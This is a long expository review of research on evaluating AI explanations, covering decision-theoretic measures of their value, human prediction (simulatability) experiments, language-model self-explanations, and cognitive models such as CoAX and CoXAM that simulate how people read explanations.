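In one of the paper's examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores a fixed amount *c* in between. If the probability of disease is *p*, the biopsy's expected score is also *p*, so the ideal doctor orders one whenever *p* exceeds *c*. The data are chest X-rays from a hospital database, and "disease" means that blood tests indicated heart trouble. A model predicts the disease from the X-ray, with explanations from LIME, SHAP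 and similar past cases.

The theoretic value is what the ideal doctor gains by basing each decision on the patient's X-ray instead of treating all patients alike. The human-complementary value was about 0.12, so the X-rays contained useful information that the decisions made without explanations had missed. But adding an explanation to those decisions hardly improved the ideal doctor's performance. If these explanations help, they must do so by drawing attention to something in the X-ray.

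Guo and colleagues generated the decisions by applying a fixed rule to findings in radiologists' reports, such as an enlarged heart, rather than by collecting them from doctors. The 0.12 is therefore the room for improvement over that rule, and the room for improvement over a doctor's decisions might be larger or smaller. The example doesn't provide a behavioural value, because nobody made decisions with the explanations.

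### Hotel reviews and random highlighting

Guo and colleagues did obtain behavioural values for an earlier experiment with real people. In that experiment, reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the 1,600 reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers invented the rest. A linear model classified 87% of the 320 held-out reviews correctly. Each condition had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews.

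Lai and Tan paid participants a bonus for every correct answer, which was also what they measured. Not all experiments pay for what they measure. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) warns that researchers who pay people by one scoring rule and evaluate them by another may misread the results, because the best decision under the first rule can look like a mistake under the second.

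People who saw only the review were right 51.1% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Those who also saw the model's prediction were right 61.9% of the time. Other groups saw the prediction with an explanation, which was either a heatmap shading the ten words with the largest weights in the model or a pair of similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. Another group saw a heatmap that shaded ten words at random.

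In the reanalysis, the behavioural value is the gain in accuracy over seeing the prediction alone:

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

Random shading provided about 70% of the benefit of the real heatmap. It contained no information about the model's reasons, so most of the gain probably had little to do with understanding those reasons. The model was far more accurate than the participants, so anything that led them to agree with it more often would have made them more accurate. They agreed with it on 78.7% of reviews when they saw the real heatmap and on 73.4% when they saw the random one. The model was right on 87% of reviews, so someone who agreed with it on a random 78.7% of them would be right 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 ≈ 71%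 of the time. The group that saw the real heatmap was right 72.5% of the time, so how often it agreed with the model accounts for nearly all of its accuracy.

Lai and Tan take the difference between 78.7% and 73.4% as evidence that people got something from the real weights beyond "the placebo effect". They may be right, but the comparison shows only that the real heatmap was more persuasive. People who saw it did not agree with the model significantly more often when it was right than when it was wrong. If the model had been worse than the participants, the same persuasion would have made them less accurate.

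Participants in the experiment also seem to have been too reluctant to follow a model much better than themselves, a limit that neither of the paper's two limited users has. Shaded words seem to have reduced this reluctance. Telling people that the model was 87% accurate raised their accuracy to 74.6%, slightly more than any explanation did. A behavioural value can't show whether an explanation informed people or just made them less reluctant, unless the experiment includes a condition like the random heatmap. The real heatmap added only about 0.03 over the random one, and their confidence intervals overlap.

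The paper also reanalyses an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which participants judged whether product reviews were positive. The gains from explanations were all between −0.02 and 0.01.

### Objections to the framework

Many uses of explanations have no agreed utility function. Doctors, for example, may weigh a missed disease differently in younger and older patients. For yes-or-no states, Guo and colleagues break every utility function down into threshold rules, each of which favours acting when the probability of "yes" exceeds some level *μ*. If one signal is at least as good as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for every utility function, so the comparison doesn't require agreement on one. An evaluator can also report the lowest value over a range of plausible thresholds. The range should exclude extreme cases, such as a doctor who would order a biopsy at any probability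 above zero, because an X-ray has no value to that doctor and the lowest value would therefore be zero.

This deals with disagreements about how to weigh errors, but a developer who wants to "understand" a model may not be able to list the states and actions. Hullman answers that being forced to list them is useful, because otherwise nobody can say what a good result would be. Hullman also accepts that a task can be set up in many ways and that "you have to choose one to study".

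The benchmark is hard to estimate because no two hotel reviews are the same. An ideal user who learned the probabilities from the data could memorise the answer to each review and look perfect. Guo and colleagues therefore *coarsen* the data: they sort similar reviews into clusters and let the ideal user see only the cluster. They choose the clusters that give the highest benchmark, as long as scores on two halves of the data differ by no more than about 0.01.

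But a person who reads the whole review then has more information than the "ideal" user and could in principle beat the benchmark. Proposition 1 can fail too, since an explanation of the original review may contain information that its cluster doesn't. The paper advises showing participants the coarsened version as well. Lai and Tan's participants had read the full reviews years before the reanalysis, so its benchmarks are estimates that people could have exceeded.

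People may also know things that are not in the file, as when the loan officer has heard that the applicant just lost their job. This doesn't affect Proposition 1, since an ideal user with the same knowledge could still work out the explanation. It does affect the ceiling, because *R(X)* no longer includes everything the officer knows. Guo and colleagues treat the officer's decisions as a summary of that knowledge, and if an ideal user does better with the file and the decisions than with the file alone, they use the higher score as the ceiling. The summary is crude, because "refuse" doesn't show how worried the officer was or why. It could therefore miss the value of an explanation that showed the officer that the model had not used employment.

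Finally, some people think understanding matters for its own sake, and the framework can partly accommodate this view. Researchers can ask people how likely they think each state is, as well as what they would do, and compare their stated beliefs with the ideal user's. Hullman points out that this can show whether people missed the information in an explanation or understood it but failed to act on it.

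People also want explanations for reasons that have less to do with accuracy. Readers discussed some of these in comments on *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post in which Hullman introduced the framework. One wrote that a radiologist who is responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably refuse to use a system they can't review, however accurate it is. Another thought that giving people reasons is part of respecting them, and imagined a loan officer who learns that a model rejected an applicant because being transgender made the applicant's job less secure. The officer might approve the loan out of fairness, and the explanation would then have made the decision worse if the utility function counts only repayments.

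Hullman agreed that an account of explanations should cover cases where the decision problem is misspecified. A lender could change the utility function to penalize unfair refusals, and the explanation would then have positive value. But the lender would first have to know about the problem, and in this case the lender learned of it from the explanation.

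## Testing interpretability by asking people to predict the system

One way to test whether people understand a system is to ask them to predict its outputs. In experiments, *simulatability* is a score for how well they do this. Lipton used the term differently, calling a model simulatable if a person can work through it by hand. A person can score well in an experiment without ever having seen the model's workings.

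There are two main tests:

- In *forward simulation*, the person sees an input, often with an explanation, and predicts the output.
- In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input and its output, often with an explanation, and predicts the output for an altered input *x′*. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed a version in which the person has to find a change that alters the output.

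The applicant from the first section scored 366 points, and the lender approves scores of 385 and above. In a forward test, a loan officer would see the file and predict whether the scorecard approves it. In a counterfactual test, the officer might predict whether it would approve the same applicant with 55% of the credit limit in use instead of 65%. It would still refuse, because the change adds only 10 points. An officer who has learned that heavy borrowers get refused could pass the forward test and still get the counterfactual one wrong.

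### What a correct prediction proves

Someone who knows how a system works should be able to predict what it will do in new cases. Prediction tests check this without relying on people's opinions of their own understanding. But people can predict better or worse than their understanding would suggest.

People can often predict a system's output well just by knowing the task. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used a model that predicts from personal records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model is right about 83% of the time, so anyone who knew the true incomes could predict its output equally often without knowing how it works.

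Conversely, a developer may know exactly what a model with hundreds of weights computes but fail to predict its output because they can't add up the weights in the time allowed. Memory can also limit people's predictions. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples once they could no longer look at them.

To separate knowledge of the system from knowledge of the task, researchers can test people on the system's errors. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so a participant who always gave the true answer would score only 50%. They also tested people on cases that had not been explained to them, because a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability and so reveals its output. The developer who understands the model but is slow could still score poorly, so researchers have to allow more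 time or measure speed separately.

### How much explanations help

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with the income model and others with a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Participants first made predictions without explanations, then saw explanations and predicted the same cases again, so any improvement should come from the explanations.

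The researchers compared five kinds of explanation: LIME, rules, similar typical cases, a series of edits that changes the output, and a combination of all four. Without explanations, participants predicted the system's output correctly 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. The only statistically significant gains were 11 percentage points from LIME on the income data and 10 points from typical cases in counterfactual tests.

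Even these gains are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals extended roughly 9 points either side of the estimates, and the paper reports twenty such comparisons on overlapping data, about one of which would look significant by chance. The study was also too small to rule out moderate benefits from the other explanations.

One test item shows how an accurate explanation can fail. The model had rated a review positive, and the rule given as an explanation was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The altered review had "teary" instead and two other changes, and the model rated it negative. The rule gave a sufficient condition for a positive rating, but participants needed to know what the model would do without the word "bittersweet". Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after participants had seen explanations.

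Earlier studies disagreed about whether rules or weights help people more. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested both with 340 people, who completed 27,600 trials. The participants predicted how neural networks would rate the quality of wines and whether they would classify mushrooms as edible. Weights helped most with wine, where the features had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were not roughly linear. Some of the earlier disagreement may therefore come from the researchers' choice of data. People also found rules, but not weights, harder to apply from memory than with the explanation in front of them.

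### New concepts take longer than extra lines

Prediction tests can also show which features of an explanation make it hard to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to aliens. They chose aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or say whether altering one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was right.

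The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. Each new defined concept added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra line added about 1 second. Repeating the same conditions in more lines had no clear effect. Questions about a change usually took longest, and people got them wrong more often.

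Surprisingly, people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions each time instead of giving it a name and a definition. So the lender's rule list would probably be quicker to read if the rule used the words "share of the credit limit in use" instead of "net revolving burden", with the term defined in a glossary.

None of these kinds of complexity clearly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think the differences appeared in response times because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed. People with less time or patience might make more mistakes instead of taking longer.

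### Understanding a model and missing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's output also notice when that output is wrong. In its four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model.

In the first experiment, the model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predicted prices, so only the presentation of the model differed. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

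People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worst, behind even those who saw no weights. So showing people how a model works can make its output harder to predict if there is too much to take in.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it priced the apartment far too high. Participants who could see the weights had the information they needed to find this mistake, but they stayed closer to the model's price than participants who could not see them.

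The result was the same in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels, but not in a third, in which people estimated every price before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. The effect appeared again in the fourth experiment, but warning people that the apartment was unusual largely removed it.

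This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since such a warning would help people who had missed the bathrooms for any reason. People may also have adopted the model's way of pricing. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants who saw the two-feature model's weights gave estimates close to its predictions before seeing them. If they had learned to value every bathroom at $350,000, they would have repeated the model's mistake because they understood how the model worked.

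### Ratings, predictions and decisions

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than testing their predictions. Hase and Bansal had participants rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system gave its output. On film reviews, LIME received the highest average rating but improved prediction accuracy by only 1 percentage point. Higher ratings did not reliably accompany correct predictions, although the data could not rule out a modest relationship. In the alien experiments, by contrast, people rated explanations that took them longer to use as harder to use. They may have been rating speed itself, because they were online workers who earned more per hour by finishing quickly.

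A good result on a prediction test doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals with a simulated AI's explanations of its judgements about the meals' fat content. Some explanations showed similar meals, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would say. In another, 65 people judged the fat content themselves with the help of the AI's recommendations and explanations.

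| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People predicted the AI equally accurately with either explanation, and their preferences reversed when they had to make decisions. The people making decisions also trusted the ingredient lists more, although they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. Buçinca and colleagues think the prediction task requires more attention, because people have to think about the AI to predict it but can judge a meal while barely reading the explanation.

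The prediction task had another weakness. Participants saw the true fat content of each meal, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so they could have scored 75% by always giving the true answer. They scored 64%, which is weak evidence of whether they understood the AI.

Asking people to think aloud may also change how they use explanations. In a follow-up, 11 people thought aloud while making decisions, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. If talking makes people more attentive, user models based on such sessions, including the one from Rawshan and colleagues, may describe people as reasoning more carefully than they normally do.

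### Predicting language models

These experiments all used models that output a single number or one of a few options. Language models can answer almost any question and can write their own explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict how it would answer altered versions. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

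With explanations, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be due to chance. Some explanations misled people. One compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. On questions that changed an assumption behind the original, people were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

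Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which may look like a direct view of how they work. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people understand this text in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, and recorded whether a later sentence changed when the model regenerated it. Then 80 people with university degrees tried to pick which of four sentences had caused the change when removed.

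Participants correctly identified which earlier sentence a later one depended on 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. In one problem, about a man running sprints, the sentence giving the length of each sprint depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not on the sentence that stated the distance. The result doesn't show that people would fail to predict a model's final answer, because the problems were simple arithmetic that the models always solved, and a different next sentence could still lead to the same solution.

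People who write instructions for a language model also have to predict how it will behave. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted its personality. They misjudged the strength of 11 of 15 traits, expecting too much empathy and honesty and too little flattery. The researchers scored these predictions against measurements of activity inside the model, not against what the chatbots said. The predictions rose and fell with the measurements for every trait, so the participants had some idea of what their instructions would do, and part of the error may come from converting between the two scales.

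About half the participants then saw a chart of the measured traits. They reported more trust in their chatbot than the others did (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7), but they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour and didn't revise their instructions more often.

There is less direct evidence about agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel on a person's behalf. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes first-time users whose expectations often did not match what the agents did. Some thought they had to split a task into steps and assign them one at a time. But the researchers tested the agents' usability, not how well people could predict what the agents would do.

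Newer experiments mostly support the earlier findings. Explanations still raise confidence more than accuracy, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues again found counterfactual questions harder than forward ones. None of the newer experiments tested whether seeing a model's workings makes it harder for people to correct its mistakes, so the evidence for this still comes from the apartment study, which found the effect in three of four experiments.

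### The same explanation for different people

An explanation can't improve the predictions of someone who already knows what it contains, so two people can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose a lender's model handles 80 of 100 applications in the usual way, refusing applicants with heavy debts and recent late payments and approving the rest. The other 20 are joint applications from people who also have heavy debts and recent late payments, and the model approves them all. The lender could give its staff a note describing the usual pattern or one saying that the model approves every joint application.

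An experienced officer expects the usual pattern on every file. A new officer has no expectations and guesses whenever the note doesn't help.

| Correct predictions out of 100 | No note | Usual pattern | Joint applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced officer | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| New officer | 50 | 80 | 60 |

The note about joint applications is better for the experienced officer and worse for the new one. The ranking also depends on the test. If the joint approvals are the model's only errors, a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs would contain 50 joint applications in every 100 files. The new officer would then average 75 correct predictions with the note about joint applications and 50 with the other, so the joint-application note would be better for both officers. Testing on errors shows whether people know the system, but it also favours explanations of unusual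 cases over ones that help with ordinary files.

There is some evidence of such differences when programs make the predictions. Hong and Roth also used two language models as predictors, and GPT-4's explanations helped the weaker model more. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate.

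The evidence from people is more limited. Levy and colleagues found no effect of education or experience with AI, but nearly everyone scored close to what they would have by guessing, which left little room for a difference to appear. Hase and Bansal recruited only students with some technical training because the explanations being tested involved probabilities, so their results may not apply to people without that training.

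Prior beliefs also affect what people conclude from a system's past answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people estimating whether a language model would answer a question correctly, before and after seeing its answer to a different question. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer did not change people's estimates. When it did, a program could partly predict the change from the questions, so people's inferences followed patterns.

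These patterns come from people's ideas about which abilities go together, but a language model's abilities may not go together in the same way. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. Someone who sees it solve the harder problems will probably give it the easier ones too. It could then make more mistakes in use than a weaker model that people realise can only do arithmetic. Using their data on how people generalise, the researchers found this kind of overconfidence about the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4, in situations where mistakes have serious consequences.

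## Simulated users: cognitive models and language models

User studies rarely produce as much data as researchers would like. Hase and Bansal's study, for instance, was too small to rule out moderate benefits from most of the explanations it tested. A program that reads explanations in a person's place can make as many predictions as researchers want. What researchers can learn about people from those predictions depends on how the program gets from the explanation to an answer. Some simulated users only learn statistical patterns, some follow steps that researchers have observed in people, and language models draw on a great deal of knowledge that researchers don't control.

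### A predictor trained on explanations

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) replaces the participants in a user study with ordinary machine learning models, called agents. An agent receives what a participant would see, such as an applicant's features and a table of attributions. During training it also receives the correct answer to the study's question. Its accuracy on new cases then measures how much the explanation reveals about the answer. The agent uses no human data. It is closer to an ideal user than to a real one, although it has to learn the probabilities from examples.

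Chen and colleagues trained a separate agent for each explanation and compared the agents on three questions:

- *Forward simulation:* what will the model predict for this case?
- *Counterfactual reasoning:* would the model's output rise if a particular feature rose?
- *Data bugs:* did the model's training data contain a particular error? In one version, the researchers had overwritten the ages of 10% of high earners with the average age, 38.

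For forward simulation, they compared the agents with Hase and Bansal's participants. For each of the other questions, they recruited 80 people online, 20 per explanation. The agents' figures below come from the largest amounts of data the researchers tried.

| Question | Explanation | Agent correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
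| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Data bug | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | None | 67% | 41% |

When one explanation gave the agent a large advantage, it also gave people one. LIME was best for counterfactual questions, and SHAP was much better for finding the bug. But the agents were far more accurate than people throughout, and Chen and colleagues warn against using an agent's accuracy to predict people's. They want researchers to use the agents to choose which explanations to test in user studies.

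The forward simulation results are only loosely comparable, because the agents saw an explanation of every test case and Hase and Bansal's participants did not. With LIME, that explanation reveals the model's output.

This kind of simulated user leaves out a mistake that some people probably made on counterfactual questions, which was to misread SHAP scores. Even when a feature has a positive SHAP score, raising it further may lower the output. People who saw SHAP scores were right only 41% of the time, with a margin of about 6 points, which is below chance but not significantly worse than people with no explanation. An agent would not keep misreading the scores, because it is trained on the right answers and can learn to treat a misleading sign as its opposite.

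### Comparing an explanation with one's own

A simulated user can predict misreadings only if it includes some account of how people interpret what they see. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* that people start by expecting an AI to decide as they would, and then compare its explanation with the one they would have given.

The theory covers *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. Suppose a photograph contains a quill and a toaster, and somebody has to guess which label the classifier chose. If the map highlights the feather, it resembles the map that this person would draw to justify "quill", so they lean towards "quill". Bayes' rule turns this into a formula for the belief that the classifier chose label *c*, given the image *x* and the map *e*:

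*P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x)*

The sum runs over the possible labels. *P(c | x)* is the person's belief before they see the map, and *p(e | c, x)* measures how well the map fits the label:

*p(e | c, x) = λ · exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]*

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and compares the real map with the one people would draw for that label. The exponential form comes from a law the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed for how people generalise from one thing to another. The researchers estimated only one parameter from people's answers, *λ*, which sets how quickly the fit declines as the maps diverge.

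For example, suppose someone initially gives "quill" a 30% chance. The map's similarity is 0.8 to the one they would draw for the quill and 0.3 to the one they would draw for the toaster, and *λ* is 3. The map multiplies the odds of "quill" by *exp(3 × 0.5)* ≈ 4.5, which raises its probability from 30% to about 66%.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 images, 59 of which the classifier had misclassified. They had 41 people guess the classifier's label without a map and 46 guess with one, while another 137 marked the regions they thought would justify each label. Without maps, people chose the true label 73% of the time, as expected if they assumed the classifier would label images as they would. Maps made people's guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate when the classifier was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right. On 33 of the images, maps made guesses less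 accurate overall.

The theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers across the images. Part of this comes from *P(c | x)*, the initial beliefs, which the researchers took directly from the people who saw no maps. The full formula, which adds the comparison of maps, predicted answers on left-out images significantly better than the initial beliefs alone, and better than a version that compared the maps pixel by pixel.

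A practical drawback is that researchers must recruit people to draw the expected explanation on each new image before they can simulate a reader's response to it.

### How CoAX simulates memory

CoAX, Rawshan and colleagues' cognitive model, simulates people who guess a model's output from a table of five features. The simulated people see either no explanation, signed attributions like the scorecard's points, or *importance scores*, which give the size of each feature's influence but not its direction.

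The researchers took CoAX's strategies from what their 20 students said while thinking aloud:

- *Sensitive features.* Watch the same few features in every case, because they seem to separate the two outcomes, and ignore everything else, including any explanation.
- *Salient features.* Look at the features with the highest importance scores in this case, and recall past cases with similar values.
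- *Attribution sum.* Add up the influences towards each outcome. With importance scores, this means working out each direction from memory.
- *Importance patterns.* Learn which patterns of scores go with which outcome, without looking at the feature values. One student picked a type of wine whenever vinegar taint mattered more than alcohol.

CoAX also includes random guessing, for people who do not try. Most of the other strategies involve remembering past cases, which CoAX simulates in four steps:

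1. Each stored case has an *activation* that falls with the time *Δt* since the person saw it: *A = −λ ln Δt*. Following earlier memory research, *λ* is 0.5 for everyone. (It is unrelated to the *λ* in the saliency formula.)
2. The person cannot recall a case whose activation is below a threshold *ρ*. If *ρ* is −1.5, a case disappears after *e³* ≈ 20 units of time.
3. Each remaining case gets a weight that depends on its similarity and recency: *S = exp(−αd + A)*. Here *d* is its distance from the new case on the features the person attends to, and *α* sets how much distance matters.
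4. The probability of an answer is its share of the total weight: *P(y | x) = Σ S (cases with outcome y) / Σ S (all recalled cases)*.

With *λ* at 0.5, the weight simplifies to *exp(−αd) / √Δt*. Suppose *α* is 10 and a loan officer remembers two files. The model approved the first, which is at a distance of 0.1 from the new file and which the officer saw 16 units of time ago, so its weight is *e⁻¹ / 4* ≈ 0.092. The model refused the second, which is at a distance of 0.2 and which the officer saw one unit ago, so its weight is *e⁻²* ≈ 0.135. The simulated officer therefore predicts a refusal with a probability of about 60%. If the officer's memories did not fade, the probability would be 27%.

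The attribution sum uses memory only to fill in missing directions. CoAX adds the signed influences and converts the total into a probability, so a total near zero gives a probability near 0.5.

### What the 335 participants did

Each of the 335 online participants made 72 test predictions. Participants in groups that had explanations made half of these predictions with the explanation hidden. For each set of 18 predictions, Rawshan and colleagues fitted the parameters of every strategy and kept the strategy that best described the answers.

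Many people seem to have ignored the importance scores. Even when the scores were on the screen, the sensitive-features strategy, which doesn't use them, fitted best in 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the data. In the think-aloud study, one student said they gave up on the scores because relying on them sometimes led to wrong answers. Across the whole experiment, random guessing was the best fit for another 14% of participants.

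These percentages are inferences from people's answers. Two strategies can fit 18 answers almost equally well, and the analysis could not have detected a strategy that none of the 20 students mentioned.

CoAX reproduced most of the differences between explanations. The table shows the share of correct predictions with the explanation visible.

| Data | None: people | None: CoAX | Importance: people | Importance: CoAX | Signed: people | Signed: CoAX |
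|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68% | 61% | 80% | 77% | 86% | 79% |
| Forest type | 58% | 56% | 62% | 65% | 95% | 96% |
| Wine quality | 61% | 65% | 65% | 66% | 84% | 81% |

With signed attributions, someone can get the answer just by checking which colour of bar has the greater total length, so the high scores here can overstate what people learned. On the forest data, people who had trained with signed attributions were right 95% of the time with the bars and 57% without them, which was no better than people who had never seen an explanation. On the income data they did learn something, since they still scored 80% without the bars.

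### Does CoAX fit people better than simpler programs?

Rawshan and colleagues compared CoAX with three standard machine learning methods: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method that copies the outcomes of similar past cases, and a small neural network. They used two measures, and lower is better on both. *Negative log-likelihood* measures how improbable people's answers were under a program's predictions, and a coin toss would score 0.69. The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) adds a penalty for each fitted parameter, because a program with enough parameters can match almost any set of answers.

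| | Likelihood measure: none | importance | signed | BIC: none | importance | signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 27.7 | 27.4 | 26.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 26.7 | 27.0 | 22.3 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 27.7 | 27.4 | 21.3 |
| CoAX | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 26.0 | 25.8 | 25.7 |

CoAX has the best likelihood in all three conditions. However, the neural network and the nearest-neighbour method both have better BIC scores for signed attributions, although the paper's table marks CoAX's 25.7 in bold as the best.

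CoAX fits better than the neural network in this condition but has a worse BIC because the penalty for its extra parameters outweighs the better fit. BIC doubles the total misfit over the 18 predictions, which gives 36 × 0.31 ≈ 11 for CoAX and 36 × 0.43 ≈ 15.5 for the network. The rest of each score is the penalty, about 14.5 for CoAX and 6 for the network, which corresponds to roughly five and two fitted parameters. In the other two conditions CoAX leads by only about one point, while its scores have a standard deviation of 7 or 8 across participants. BIC also adds no penalty for choosing the best of several CoAX strategies after seeing the answers.

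CoAX fits people better than the simpler programs by likelihood, but it is doubtful that it does by BIC. CoAX's main advantage is that it describes a process that researchers can question or change. If the scores confuse people, for instance, researchers could infer from CoAX, but not from a fitted neural network, that teaching people to look at the highest-scoring features might help.

Simulated groups also closely matched the average accuracy of real groups, with a correlation of 0.99. But the researchers had fitted the simulated groups to those same people, so the match shows that CoAX can reproduce known results. Predicting new results would be a harder test.

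The virtual experiments forecast that, as the number of features rises to nine, people without explanations will become less accurate and people with signed attributions will become more accurate. In the apartment study, however, people who saw eight weights predicted the model worse than people who saw none. The two results may be compatible, because participants in the apartment study still had to multiply the weights by the features, which CoAX's bars did not require. Nine bars might also overwhelm a real person in a way that CoAX does not simulate.

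### CoXAM: choosing a strategy by its cost

CoAX assigns one strategy to a whole session, whereas CoXAM, the related model from the experiment on rules and weights, lets the simulated user switch strategies between predictions. Bin Rawshan and colleagues identified the strategies by listening to 24 students think aloud. When given weights, some students did rough sums, while others judged by eye which features had the most influence. When given rules, students followed the decision tree from branch to branch. When they had to change an input to alter the output, some repeated a change they had made before.

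CoXAM assigns each strategy a value:

*V = U − γ · E[T]*

*U* is the probability of getting the answer right, *E[T]* is the expected time in seconds, and *γ* is how much accuracy the person would give up to save a second. Based on earlier work, the researchers allowed one second for each item read and two for each calculation. Decisions also take longer when the evidence is evenly balanced. The researchers had trained a program by trial and error on other data, and it then learned to pick strategies with high values.

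Some participants saw rules on some trials and weights on others. When CoXAM simulated this group on the wine data, the simulated users preferred to follow the rules, although judging the weights by eye was slightly more accurate. Following the rules took an estimated 9.1 seconds, and judging the weights took 11.1. For someone who would give up one percentage point of accuracy to save a second, the rules are the better choice if they reduce accuracy by less than two points. This is a plausible reason for people to prefer a less accurate explanation, but it depends on assumed reading and calculation times, which Bin Rawshan and colleagues did not try to match to how long people really took.

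CoXAM also suggests why counterfactual questions are hard. It attributed about 43% of the answers from people who had rules to the habit of repeating an earlier change, a quick strategy but the least accurate one.

CoXAM's average accuracy was typically within 2 percentage points of people's on forward questions across twelve conditions, and within about 5.5 points on counterfactual questions. It also had a better BIC than simpler models of the forward answers, except for people who saw rules about mushrooms. For them, a simpler model did better by assuming that they followed the displayed tree and made occasional mistakes.

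The evidence for the counterfactual part is weaker than the paper suggests. CoXAM's BIC scores for this part are exactly twice its negative log-likelihood, so they include no penalty for its three fitted parameters. With the usual penalty, CoXAM would score worse in four of six conditions than a simple model which assumes that people change whichever features matter most to the model overall. One of the three parameters mainly governs how much people change a feature, and if the penalty covers only the other two, CoXAM still scores slightly better in all six conditions.

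### Language models that read explanations

A cognitive model needs a think-aloud study and new code for each kind of explanation, while a language model needs only a prompt. Kalo, Polat and colleagues (2025), in *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, prompted language models to play six people, including a "curious citizen" and a "data skeptic", who each questioned a chatbot about a machine learning result. Another language model graded the conversations, giving the curious citizen's an average of 5 out of 5 for correctness and 3.4 for engagement. There were no real citizens to compare with, so these grades are only one language model's assessment of conversations between two others.

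Predictions are easier to check than grades. ConSim, a protocol from 2025, tests whether an explanation helps a language model predict a text classifier:

1. The prompt describes the task and names the classes. For short biographies, these might be "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon".
2. It shows 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations.
3. The language model predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts, without explanations.
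4. The researchers compare its accuracy across explanations, and with prompts that contained none.

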